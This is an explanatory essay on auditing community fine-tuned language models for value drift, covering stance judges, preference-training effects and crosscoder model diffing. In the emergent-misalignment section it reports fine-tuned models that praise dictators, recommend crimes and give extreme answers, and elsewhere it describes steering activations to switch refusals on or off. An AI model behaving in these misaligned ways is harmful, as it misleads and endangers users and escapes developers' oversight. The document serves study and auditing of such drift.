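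The judge's own values could cause errors like these. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to everyday prompts, and had 21 models answer the same prompts. People's choices varied widely, but in English all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. A judge with the same lean may treat secular advice as neutral and religious advice as taking a position.

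Bhatia and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 25,000 replies, and it chose the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time. The labels are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of GPT-4o alone, but both judges could share a bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, used a main judge from a developer whose models were not being tested, and had two people rate 50 pairs of replies without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers also hid the names of the countries, which hardly changed the scores. A reviewer of the congregation's model could similarly have all replies rewritten in one plain style before judging them. The human check should cover both models and every topic. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people labeled 20 replies on each of the ten topics.

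### Stances that came with ordinary training data

Bhatia and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using one of two popular datasets each time. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. Both datasets are used to teach models to follow instructions and were not meant to teach values.

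Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its share of neutral replies on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came early, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that share by only 0.01 but raised support for immigration by 0.15. Judge error as large as that in the congregation example could not account for the 0.38 rise.

The training data explain the difference fairly well. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples similar to their questions and had GPT-4o judge the stance of each. It rated 72% of the WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% resembled refusals and 38% discussed the topic in a balanced way. A fine-tune can become more "neutral" by refusing to answer, so a reviewer should report refusals separately here too.

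The researchers then applied preference training on two standard datasets. They used DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning method that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point) and SimPO (a method related to DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point). They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift".

Their figures only partly support that. Training on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, raised support for climate action by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. On immigration, the rises were 0.02, 0.11 and 0.18. The 0.27 rise with SimPO is well above the 0.15 effect they cite for supervised tuning on Alpaca, although that effect was on a different topic. Preference training usually moved stances less than supervised tuning on WildChat did, but a reviewer can't assume that it leaves them unchanged.

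### Preference pairs that do differ in values

In the standard datasets, the preferred and the rejected answer usually take almost the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style. To test whether this explains the small shifts, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once in favour of a position and once against it. They trained one set of models to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the share of answers taking the trained stance changed for Llama-3-3B, which had already been fine-tuned on WildChat.

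| Method | Immigration, trained to support | Immigration, trained to oppose | Abortion, trained to support | Abortion, trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

When the preferred and rejected answers in the training data clearly differed in values, DPO changed the model's stances drastically. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already tends towards and moves it only partway towards unlikely ones. This explanation fits the results on immigration but not those on abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90.

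The paper attributes the differences between the methods to their formulas. But it used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the other two, so each DPO update could be about 20 times larger. These are recommended settings, but they make it impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the method. PPO also may not always cause so little drift. In models first trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. However, the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in that condition, so at least one set must be wrong.

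The experiment also shows a problem with the topic names. For "family and relationship values", the supportive answers favoured diverse families and the opposing ones favoured traditional families. Training Llama with DPO on the supportive answers raised the share of "support" by 0.21, but training it on the opposing answers also raised that share, by 0.18. The judge saw only the topic's name, and a defence of traditional marriage can reasonably count as support for family values. A reviewer should give the judge a full statement instead, such as "adult children should follow their parents' wishes".

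Zhang, Milli and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary preference data. They trained models on replies from PRISM, using GPT-4o to pick whichever reply better matched a chosen value, such as traditional over secular. The trained models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. Fine-tuning on sets of four deliberately different replies to each prompt, all written by one model, raised the win rate to between 70% and 90%. GPT-4o both chose the training replies and scored the results, so its errors could inflate the higher win rate. Even so, a community that collects votes on near-identical replies probably won't teach its model much about the community's values.

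### When the subject is bookkeeping or food safety

Fine-tuning on WildChat and Alpaca changed pretrained models, whose stances may be easier to shift than a finished assistant's. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a finished assistant, GPT-4.1, on sets of 50 to 200 examples that looked harmless and passed content moderation (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, 2026).

Fine-tuning on two hundred economics answers with a free-market slant moved the model to the right on subjects the data didn't cover, such as criminal justice and the environment. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it left by a similar amount. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written like a consultant's advice, moved it left almost as far. Even a balanced set of economics answers moved it to the right, so a fine-tune intended as a neutral placebo can still shift the model's values.

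Style affected the model separately from content. Graham and colleagues wrote accurate food safety advice in two versions, one plain and one in the voice of a wellness magazine. Training on the plain version slightly lowered the model's score for credulity about health claims, by 0.06, while training on the wellness version raised it by 0.49. The wellness model also pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58, down from 0.74. Many community fine-tunes are meant to change a model's voice, and this is good evidence that doing so can also change its behavior in other ways.

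The usual size of such shifts is less clear. The economics data had about half the effect or less on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model closer to what a community could train. On OpinionQA, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. OpinionQA and the judge use different scales, so these small changes don't show that the judge's ratings were inflated. A forced-choice test without a judge also gave the same pattern across subjects.

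A model can pick up values even from data that contains no opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of "teacher" models to side with opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions of one kind (school maths, general knowledge or common-sense puzzles). Smaller models trained on those answers leaned towards their teacher's group in every combination tested. A community with little text in its own language might well use a larger model to write its training examples, and reading those examples would not reveal the values they pass on.

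Total divergence therefore isn't evidence of what a community chose. If a Kiswahili health model differs from its base on immigration, the cause could be the community's views, the tone of the training examples, the model that generated them, or the training process. A placebo helps separate these causes only if it has the same tone and source as the community's examples. The reviewer should compare each topic that shifted with the community's stated purpose, and ask the community about any shifts that purpose doesn't explain. If the training data are available, judging the stances they express, as Bhatia and colleagues did, may identify where a shift came from, but not whether anyone wanted it.

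### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In the extreme case, called emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the apparent purpose of the examples mattered more than the code.

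Later studies differ on how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and found that stopping training earlier could prevent most cases. But some kinds of data can also cause it in smaller models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 41%.

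Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model, but most of that rapid recovery vanished when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared fine-tunes from 13 datasets on eight kinds of misconduct and found that models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so the rate alone is a poor guide to what went wrong.

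A community is unlikely to train on insecure code, but it might include unsound medical or financial advice that its members sincerely believe. Training on such advice could shift a model's values in ways the community didn't intend. Graham and colleagues' model trained on false food-safety advice gave extreme answers 69% of the time when asked open questions, such as what it thinks about a particular group of people, while GPT-4.1 never did.

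A reviewer should therefore ask some open questions far from the community's subject and read individual replies as well as checking the average. If 6% of replies are misaligned, 50 independent replies have a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are misaligned, it takes about 300 replies to reach the same chance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment is uneven across questions, so the replies should cover many of them. Later work also looks for signs of misalignment inside the model.

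### Prompts in people's own words

Testing models on eleven fixed topics can reveal shifts only on those topics. Community Alignment, a public dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released alongside their survey, covers a wider range. Its 3,603 paid annotators, in the same five countries, made 233,319 comparisons between replies, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The survey's 15,000 participants did not contribute to the dataset.

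The annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves. According to *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset on values, they were told to talk about something that was important to them or represented their values, such as religion, work or family. Other prompts came from the researchers, so a reviewer looking for value-laden prompts should keep only those the annotators wrote, as *PLURAL* does.

Prompts like these can reveal values without asking for an opinion. In an example from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply offers the support of faith, while another says that healing takes time. A stance judge with a list of political topics would have nothing to classify here, but a congregation may want its model to change in this way. The reviewer can give the judge one reply from each model and have it pick the one that draws more on religious faith. Zhang,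 Milli and colleagues' judge was right in 80% to 91% of such comparisons, depending on the language and the value. The researchers had selected and labelled those replies by hand.

The dataset also includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered. A reviewer can use these to see where people disagree about the best reply, and choose prompts on which a shift would matter to someone. But the annotators come from only five countries, and their preferences can't replace the community's own. The prompts are also public, like the survey questions, so the reviewer should add some unpublished ones from members of the community.

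## How a crosscoder compares two models from the inside

A reviewer who only reads replies finds only the shifts that the prompts bring out. The reviewer can instead give the base model and the fine-tune the same text and compare what happens inside them, which researchers call model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced a tool for this called the crosscoder. It produces a list of candidate concepts and shows how strongly each model represents them. The reviewer doesn't have to ask about each value, but does need text in which it comes up.

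### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its activations, which the later layers use. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 activations per token at each layer. A token's activations depend on that token and everything before it, so the activations at the end of a sentence carry information about the whole sentence.

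A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. Many researchers think that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of all the numbers. They also think it can represent far more concepts than it has numbers, because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It turns each activation vector h into the strengths f_j of thousands of latents, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from them:

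f_j = ReLU(e_j · h + b_j)

ĥ = Σ f_j d_j + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent either fires at some strength or contributes nothing. The decoder vector d_j is the direction that latent j adds when it fires. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_j ‖d_j‖

where ‖d_j‖ is the length, or norm, of the vector. The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second, called the L1 penalty, charges for every contribution and so keeps most latents at zero. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept, but nothing in the formula guarantees it. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theory of deep learning, warns that a low training loss doesn't imply interpretable latents.

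### One set of latents for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. The reviewer runs the same text through both models and takes the two activation vectors for each token at the same layer. The crosscoder computes one strength per latent from both vectors, but has a separate decoder vector for each model:

f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base + e_j^ft · h^ft + b_j)

ĥ^base = Σ f_j d_j^base + c^base

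ĥ^ft = Σ f_j d_j^ft + c^ft

The loss adds up the two errors and charges for both decoder vectors:

‖h^base − ĥ^base‖² + ‖h^ft − ĥ^ft‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖)

If both models represent a concept, both decoder vectors need some length. If only the fine-tune represents it, a base decoder vector would add to the sparsity penalty without reducing the reconstruction error, so training shrinks that vector towards zero.

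Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that adding the two lengths encourages this separation. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 for the fine-tune and 0.1 for the base model. The sum is 1.1, so dropping the base vector reduces the penalty by 9%. If the formula instead joined the two vectors into one, the combined length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and dropping the base part would reduce the penalty by only 0.5%.

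The relative decoder norm then shows which model a latent belongs to:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d^ft‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^ft‖, ‖d^base‖)]

It is 0 if only the base model uses the latent, 0.5 if both models use it equally, and 1 if only the fine-tune uses it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls latents from 0 to 0.1 base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and from 0.9 to 1 chat-only. The last label is "chat-only" because the paper's fine-tune is a chat model. The table applies these ranges to four invented latents from the congregation's model.

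| Apparent meaning | Base norm | Fine-tune norm | Relative norm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a family | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Duty towards parents | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Fine-tune-only |
| Declining to give an opinion | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Base-only |
| Comfort in grief | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 | None |

Suppose the family latent fires at strength 2 and the duty latent at strength 3 on "My mother wants me to stay." The family latent contributes a vector of length 1.6 to each model. The duty latent contributes a vector of length 3 to the fine-tune and one of length 0.15 to the base model.

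The fourth latent falls between the classes because the fine-tune represents the concept more strongly, but the base model had it too. A community that wants its model to give more weight to an existing concept may produce latents like this, so a reviewer should also examine those between the extremes. The cut-offs also depend on the formula. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) divides one norm by the sum of the two. By that formula, a latent reaches 0.9 for the fine-tune only when the base vector is at most a ninth as long as the fine-tune's, while in Minder and colleagues' version a fifth is enough.

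Lindsey and colleagues first tried the method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained model, with a million latents. The latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, and between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each. The researchers called the work preliminary and said they had cherry-picked their examples and could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents.

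Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated meanings. They think this is because a shared latent reduces the error for both models, so when the number of latents is limited, training keeps a model-specific one only if it helps with many kinds of text.

Shared latents can also hide changes. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, the two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents the alignment was poor or even negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. A base model already has some concept of duty to parents, and fine-tuning may change how the model uses it, so the reviewer should compare the directions of the decoder vectors as well as their lengths.

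### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues showed that a decoder norm of zero for one model doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. They identified two errors that the L1 penalty can cause.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real contribution. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the fine-tune's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's, and λ is 0.8. If the latent contributes length c to the fine-tune's reconstruction, the loss is (1 − c)² + 0.8c, which is lowest at c = 0.6, so the penalty shortens the true length by 0.4. For the base model, subtracting 0.4 from 0.3 would give a negative length, so the latent contributes nothing to that reconstruction. The relative norm is then 1 instead of 0.85, and a concept that was already in the base model looks entirely new.

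In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent duty to parents with a vector of length 1, and the concept has strength 2 in a text about caring for an elderly father. One shared latent adds a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the loss, before multiplying by λ. A base-only latent and a fine-tune-only latent together add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, and rebuild the activations just as well. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor the shared latent, which is the correct answer.

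The split is harder to spot when the two models use the concept in partly different situations. Suppose both models represent duty to parents in elder care, but only the fine-tune also represents it in career advice. Ideally, a shared latent would cover elder care and a fine-tune-only latent would cover careers. Under the L1 penalty, one "fine-tune-only" latent can cover both. The reviewer would then conclude that the whole concept was new, when the community had only extended it to careers.

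Minder and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They counted 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a latent specific to the pretrained model had nearly identical directions. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts.

### Latent scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly new direction is already present in the other model. Their test, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits a model's activations over many texts:

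β = Σ f_j(x) [h(x) · d_j^ft] / (‖d_j^ft‖² Σ f_j(x)²)

The researcher calculates β for the base model and for the fine-tune and divides the first by the second. Suppose the duty latent fires at the same strength on 100 texts. If the fine-tune represents the concept in all 100 and the base model represents it just as strongly in 60, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the fine-tune, and one near 1 means both models represent the concept equally.

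Two further ratios identify the cause. The first measures how much the concept appears in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and a high value indicates shrinkage. The second measures how much it appears in the rebuilt part, where a high value means other latents are representing the concept, which indicates decoupling. Minder and colleagues count a latent as genuinely chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Because these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, the researchers also compare the crosscoders over a range of values.

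### BatchTopK and the surviving latents

The remedy is to limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size. With a method called BatchTopK and a limit that averages 100 latents per token, training on a batch of 1,000 tokens keeps the 100,000 strongest contributions and sets the rest to zero. A short base vector then adds no penalty, so training doesn't push to remove it. Splitting a concept into two latents uses up two of the allowed activations instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

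Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as failed if its overall latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tune | Fine-tune-only latents with L1 | Failed | Fine-tune-only latents with BatchTopK | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
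| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The number of fine-tune-only latents does not measure how much a model changed. For the same two Gemma models, it was 3,176 or 134 depending on the loss used to train the crosscoder.

The last two rows matter most for a community fine-tune, which is closer to specialist training in medicine than to turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The L1 crosscoders' findings were almost all false, and the BatchTopK crosscoders found nothing. A finding of zero doesn't mean that the medical training changed nothing, because latent scaling picked out 13 latents in the medical BatchTopK crosscoder with a ratio below 0.2, which the norm cut-off had missed.

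BatchTopK misses small changes because it favours shared latents. In Minder and colleagues' example, it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 for each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 for a single model. Kassem and colleagues argue that a narrow fine-tune causes rare, small differences, so latents for those differences are seldom selected. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active latents, more chat-only latents appeared, but decoupling also increased, so the number of truly chat-specific latents didn't rise. Several later variants instead reserve part of the dictionary for shared or model-specific latents.

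Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They took the pretrained Gemma's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other.

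All the latents together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of it, so the latents don't capture much of what chat training changed.

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the chat-specific BatchTopK latents in detail. Five concern refusals, and one of these fired on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on remarks about disliking French people, while another did the reverse. Others among the 15 fired when a user asked about the model's own feelings, stated something false, left out necessary information or wanted a summary. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

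The method found real and fairly specific changes, but mostly in how an assistant conducts a conversation. None of the 15 latents represents a position on a contested moral or political question, though the refusal latents come close. This is weak evidence about what the method would find in a community fine-tune, because chat training isn't meant to teach such positions.

### How a latent gets its meaning

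Training doesn't label what a latent represents, so researchers start by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Minder and colleagues also read texts on which it fired weakly, then wrote their own to test their guess. For example, one latent's activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", which suggests that it responds mainly to questions about the model itself.

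The texts that activate a latent most strongly can suggest the wrong concept. If the duty latent fires most on sermons about honouring parents, it could represent duty to parents, religion or the style of a sermon. The reviewer should try a secular text about caring for parents and a sermon about forgiveness. Writing new texts also checks whether the latent keeps its meaning in other contexts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* searched Gemma 2 models for latents that track whether a question is answerable, and found that they transferred inconsistently to other kinds of questions.

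Reading texts for thousands of latents takes too long, so researchers have a language model label them. Minder and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B thirty texts per latent, ten from each third of its activation range, and had it write a label. They scored the label by how well it predicted which new texts would activate the latent. The texts that didn't activate it were similar in subject to those that did, which makes this a harder test than using random texts. A good score shows only that the label predicts when the latent activates, not how the latent affects the model's answers. The labelling model may also have biases about values, like the judges of free-form replies.

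To test a latent's effect directly, a researcher can steer the model by adding the latent's decoder vector to the model's activations, then read its answers. Minder and colleagues did this with the two refusal latents and the question "How do I make cheese?" The bomb-making latent led the chat model to say it couldn't give instructions, citing safety. The latent for prejudiced remarks led it to warn about stereotypes. In both cases the model still went on to discuss cheese-making.

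These are single examples, and the second required steering at five times the latent's highest recorded activation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that steering along each of several different refusal-related directions simply made the model refuse more. An increase in refusals therefore can't confirm that a latent represents one particular reason for refusing.

A latent's label and high relative norm don't show which way a value has changed. A latent for duty to parents might fire just as strongly when the model argues against that duty. The reviewer can subtract the latent from the fine-tune's activations and repeat the earlier survey questions and scenarios. If this reduces the shift towards duty, and subtracting other latents of similar strength doesn't, the latent is probably part of the cause. Kassem and colleagues also steer the base model. If steering with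 the same direction changes the base model's answers, fine-tuning may have made an existing tendency more active rather than created a new one. Minder and colleagues say the crosscoder alone isn't enough to distinguish these two cases.

### Running it on one community fine-tune

A reviewer needs the weights of both models, because an interface that returns only text doesn't give access to activations. For the fine-tuned model, an adapter is enough if the reviewer also has the base model.

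In the published experiments, Minder and colleagues used 89 million tokens of text for the medical model, and Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million for each of theirs. Storing two models' activations for 200 million tokens takes about 1.8 terabytes if each model has 2,304 activations per token and each activation takes two bytes.

Minder and colleagues estimate that, for a 2-billion-parameter model, collecting activations takes 8 hours per model on one high-end processor, training takes 10 hours, latent scaling takes 6, and finding the most activating texts takes 6. Comparing one fine-tune with its base model therefore takes 38 hours, before any labelling or steering. An 8-billion-parameter model takes two and a half to three times as long. Thirty communities with models of that size would need around 3,000 hours, which is too much compute for a first check on every submission. *Stage-Wise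 Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes an alternative that starts from a sparse autoencoder for the base model and adjusts it to the fine-tune.

Researchers usually choose a middle layer, where they expect the richest representations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also uses middle layers. Minder and colleagues caution that they studied only middle layers of small models, so a reviewer who finds nothing there can't rule out a change elsewhere in the model.

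Results also vary between runs. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer with different seeds can learn quite different latents. The reviewer should train at least two crosscoders and trust mainly the latents that appear in all of them. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can compare more than two models, so one crosscoder could cover the base, a placebo fine-tune and the community's model. Latents that the placebo shares with the community's model would probably reflect the training process rather than the community's values. None of these studies has tried this with a community fine-tune.

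The choice of text matters as much as the settings. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on web text failed to find a compact description of refusal, an important behaviour of the small chat model being studied. Training on conversations solved the problem. For a congregation's model, the sample should include moral dilemmas, requests for advice, replies written by both models, and the model's training examples if available. The conversations should also contain the usual turn markers, because many of the chat-only latents fired on them.

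Value-laden text can easily be too small a share of the training sample. Bhatia and colleagues' stance test, run on two models, would yield at most 1.4 million tokens of replies, or 0.7% of a 200-million-token sample. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* suggests that a sparse autoencoder may use many latents to describe common structure in finer detail, leaving fewer for rarer concepts. The reviewer can add value-laden text, but it has to be varied. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, training can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the sample. If duty to parents appears only in religious language, the crosscoder may learn a single latent for both.

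No crosscoder, however large, can find a latent that never fires on the sample. If the congregation's training also changed how the model talks about strikes, but no text in the sample mentions work or unions, the crosscoder has no activations from which to learn that difference.

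## What crosscoders have found about political values and small fine-tunes

Researchers have used crosscoders to find latents for political views, though not in a community fine-tune. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two separately trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta and Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found latents for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives in Qwen and a latent in Llama for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

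### Latents reserved for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to counter the standard crosscoder's bias towards shared latents. Before training, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents for Llama and 5% for Qwen, and left the rest shared. A latent reserved for Qwen is computed only from Qwen's activations and helps reconstruct only those. Its decoder vector for Llama is fixed at zero, so training can't turn it into a shared latent.

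In this design, every reserved latent has an extreme relative decoder norm even if both models represent the concept, so the norm can't show that a concept is exclusive to one model. The researchers tested this separately with what they call the exclusivity score. They trained a linear map, without using the crosscoder, that translates one model's activations into the other's. To score a Qwen latent, they translated its decoder vector, steered Qwen with the original and Llama with the translation, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a 5 means the effect didn't transfer at all.

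A latent's score can reflect a bad translation rather than a real difference between the models. In one published example, a latent for floating islands led Llama to describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated vector only made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user". The latent scored 5, although Qwen can presumably represent a floating island. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that an exclusive latent is a direction in one model with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept.

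### What steering did

Qwen declined to answer when asked about 4 June 1989 in Chinese history. After the researchers subtracted the direction of the CCP latent, it described the protests, the military crackdown and reports of civilian casualties. When they added the direction, it defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Claude rated how closely Qwen's answers to 30 prompts on sensitive subjects in China aligned with the government, and the ratings rose and fell with the steering. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. Steering with narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad made Qwen produce pro-government statements in response to the open question "What's on your mind?"

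Asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the American exceptionalism latent added, it named the United States as a leader in everything from military power to human rights. Subtracting that latent gave no interpretable result, and neither did subtracting the three narrower Chinese latents, probably because subtraction can't remove a view the model wasn't expressing. If so, the CCP latent is evidence about Qwen's ordinary answers, but the exceptionalism latent shows only what Llama writes when that latent is added.

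Only steering showed whether the CCP latent makes the model more likely to criticise or defend the Chinese government. Claude's label for the latent mentions Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists, which both critics and defenders of the government write about.

### False alarms and missed latents

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The new design found more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also raised more false alarms. They accept this because an auditor can check and discard false alarms, but has no way to examine a latent that the method missed.

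The real comparison also produced many false alarms. The two reserved sets contained 9,262 active latents with reliable labels, so the researchers had Claude flag the important ones, which left 602. Most of those covered general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had a close match in the set reserved for the other model. The researchers list nine latents as politically or ideologically interesting, and steering with five of them had clear effects. A random sample of latents with a perfect exclusivity score includes one for hiking trails and one for Django, a tool for building websites.

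A reviewer of a community fine-tune would need a different filter, because the prompt for Claude asked about harmful content and would exclude a latent for duty to parents. The same random sample includes a Qwen latent for traditional marriage customs, such as dowries and family ties through marriage. The paper doesn't investigate it, but someone studying family values would want to steer it early. Earlier research had also led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the ideological latents, so their search wasn't blind.

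The table shows how often each political latent appeared for the Llama and Qwen pair, by the share of latents reserved for each model.

| Latent | Standard crosscoder (1 run) | 1% reserved (1 run) | 3% reserved (1 run) | 5% reserved (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| American exceptionalism | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese lending abroad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hong Kong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
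| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The standard crosscoder found one broad latent for authoritarian regimes and censorship, and another for partisan language in American politics. They ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative norm, so a reviewer who read only the top thousand would have missed both. It didn't find American exceptionalism, but one run is weak evidence that it can't, because the new design also missed it in one of three runs with 5% of latents reserved. The exclusivity scores are better evidence for the new design. Most of the sampled latents it had reserved scored 5, while many of those sampled from the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents scored 1.

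### Small changes that researchers planted

A community fine-tune may differ only slightly from its base, unlike two models from different companies, which differ in nearly all their training. In preliminary runs on closely related models, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with "mirror features", where nearly the same latent appears once for each model.

Kassem and colleagues built the Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes. It makes 20% of the latents shared and reserves the other 80% for differences. It then adds a term to the loss for the activation difference Δ = h^ft − h^base:

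‖Δ − Σ f_j (d_j^ft − d_j^base)‖², summed over the non-shared latents only

Suppose a token's activations are (10, 0) in the base model and (10, 1) in the fine-tune. A shared latent that reconstructs both as (10, 0) leaves a squared error of 1 out of a total of 201, so correcting it barely reduces the ordinary training loss. In the new term, the same mistake misses the entire difference between the two activations, which only a non-shared latent can reconstruct.

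The method also uses text in which the models are likely to differ. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 random prompts and the fine-tune answer another 100,000, then ran every answer through both models. This doesn't require knowing what the fine-tune was about. In two settings, they also left the fine-tuning data out of the crosscoder's training and still found the main latents, which would help a reviewer who has only an adapter.

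It's hard to tell which of these changes matters most. The new term has a weight of only 0.005, and the paper reports no run without it. A simpler approach is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on Δ. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that this found many more chat-specific latents than a crosscoder did.

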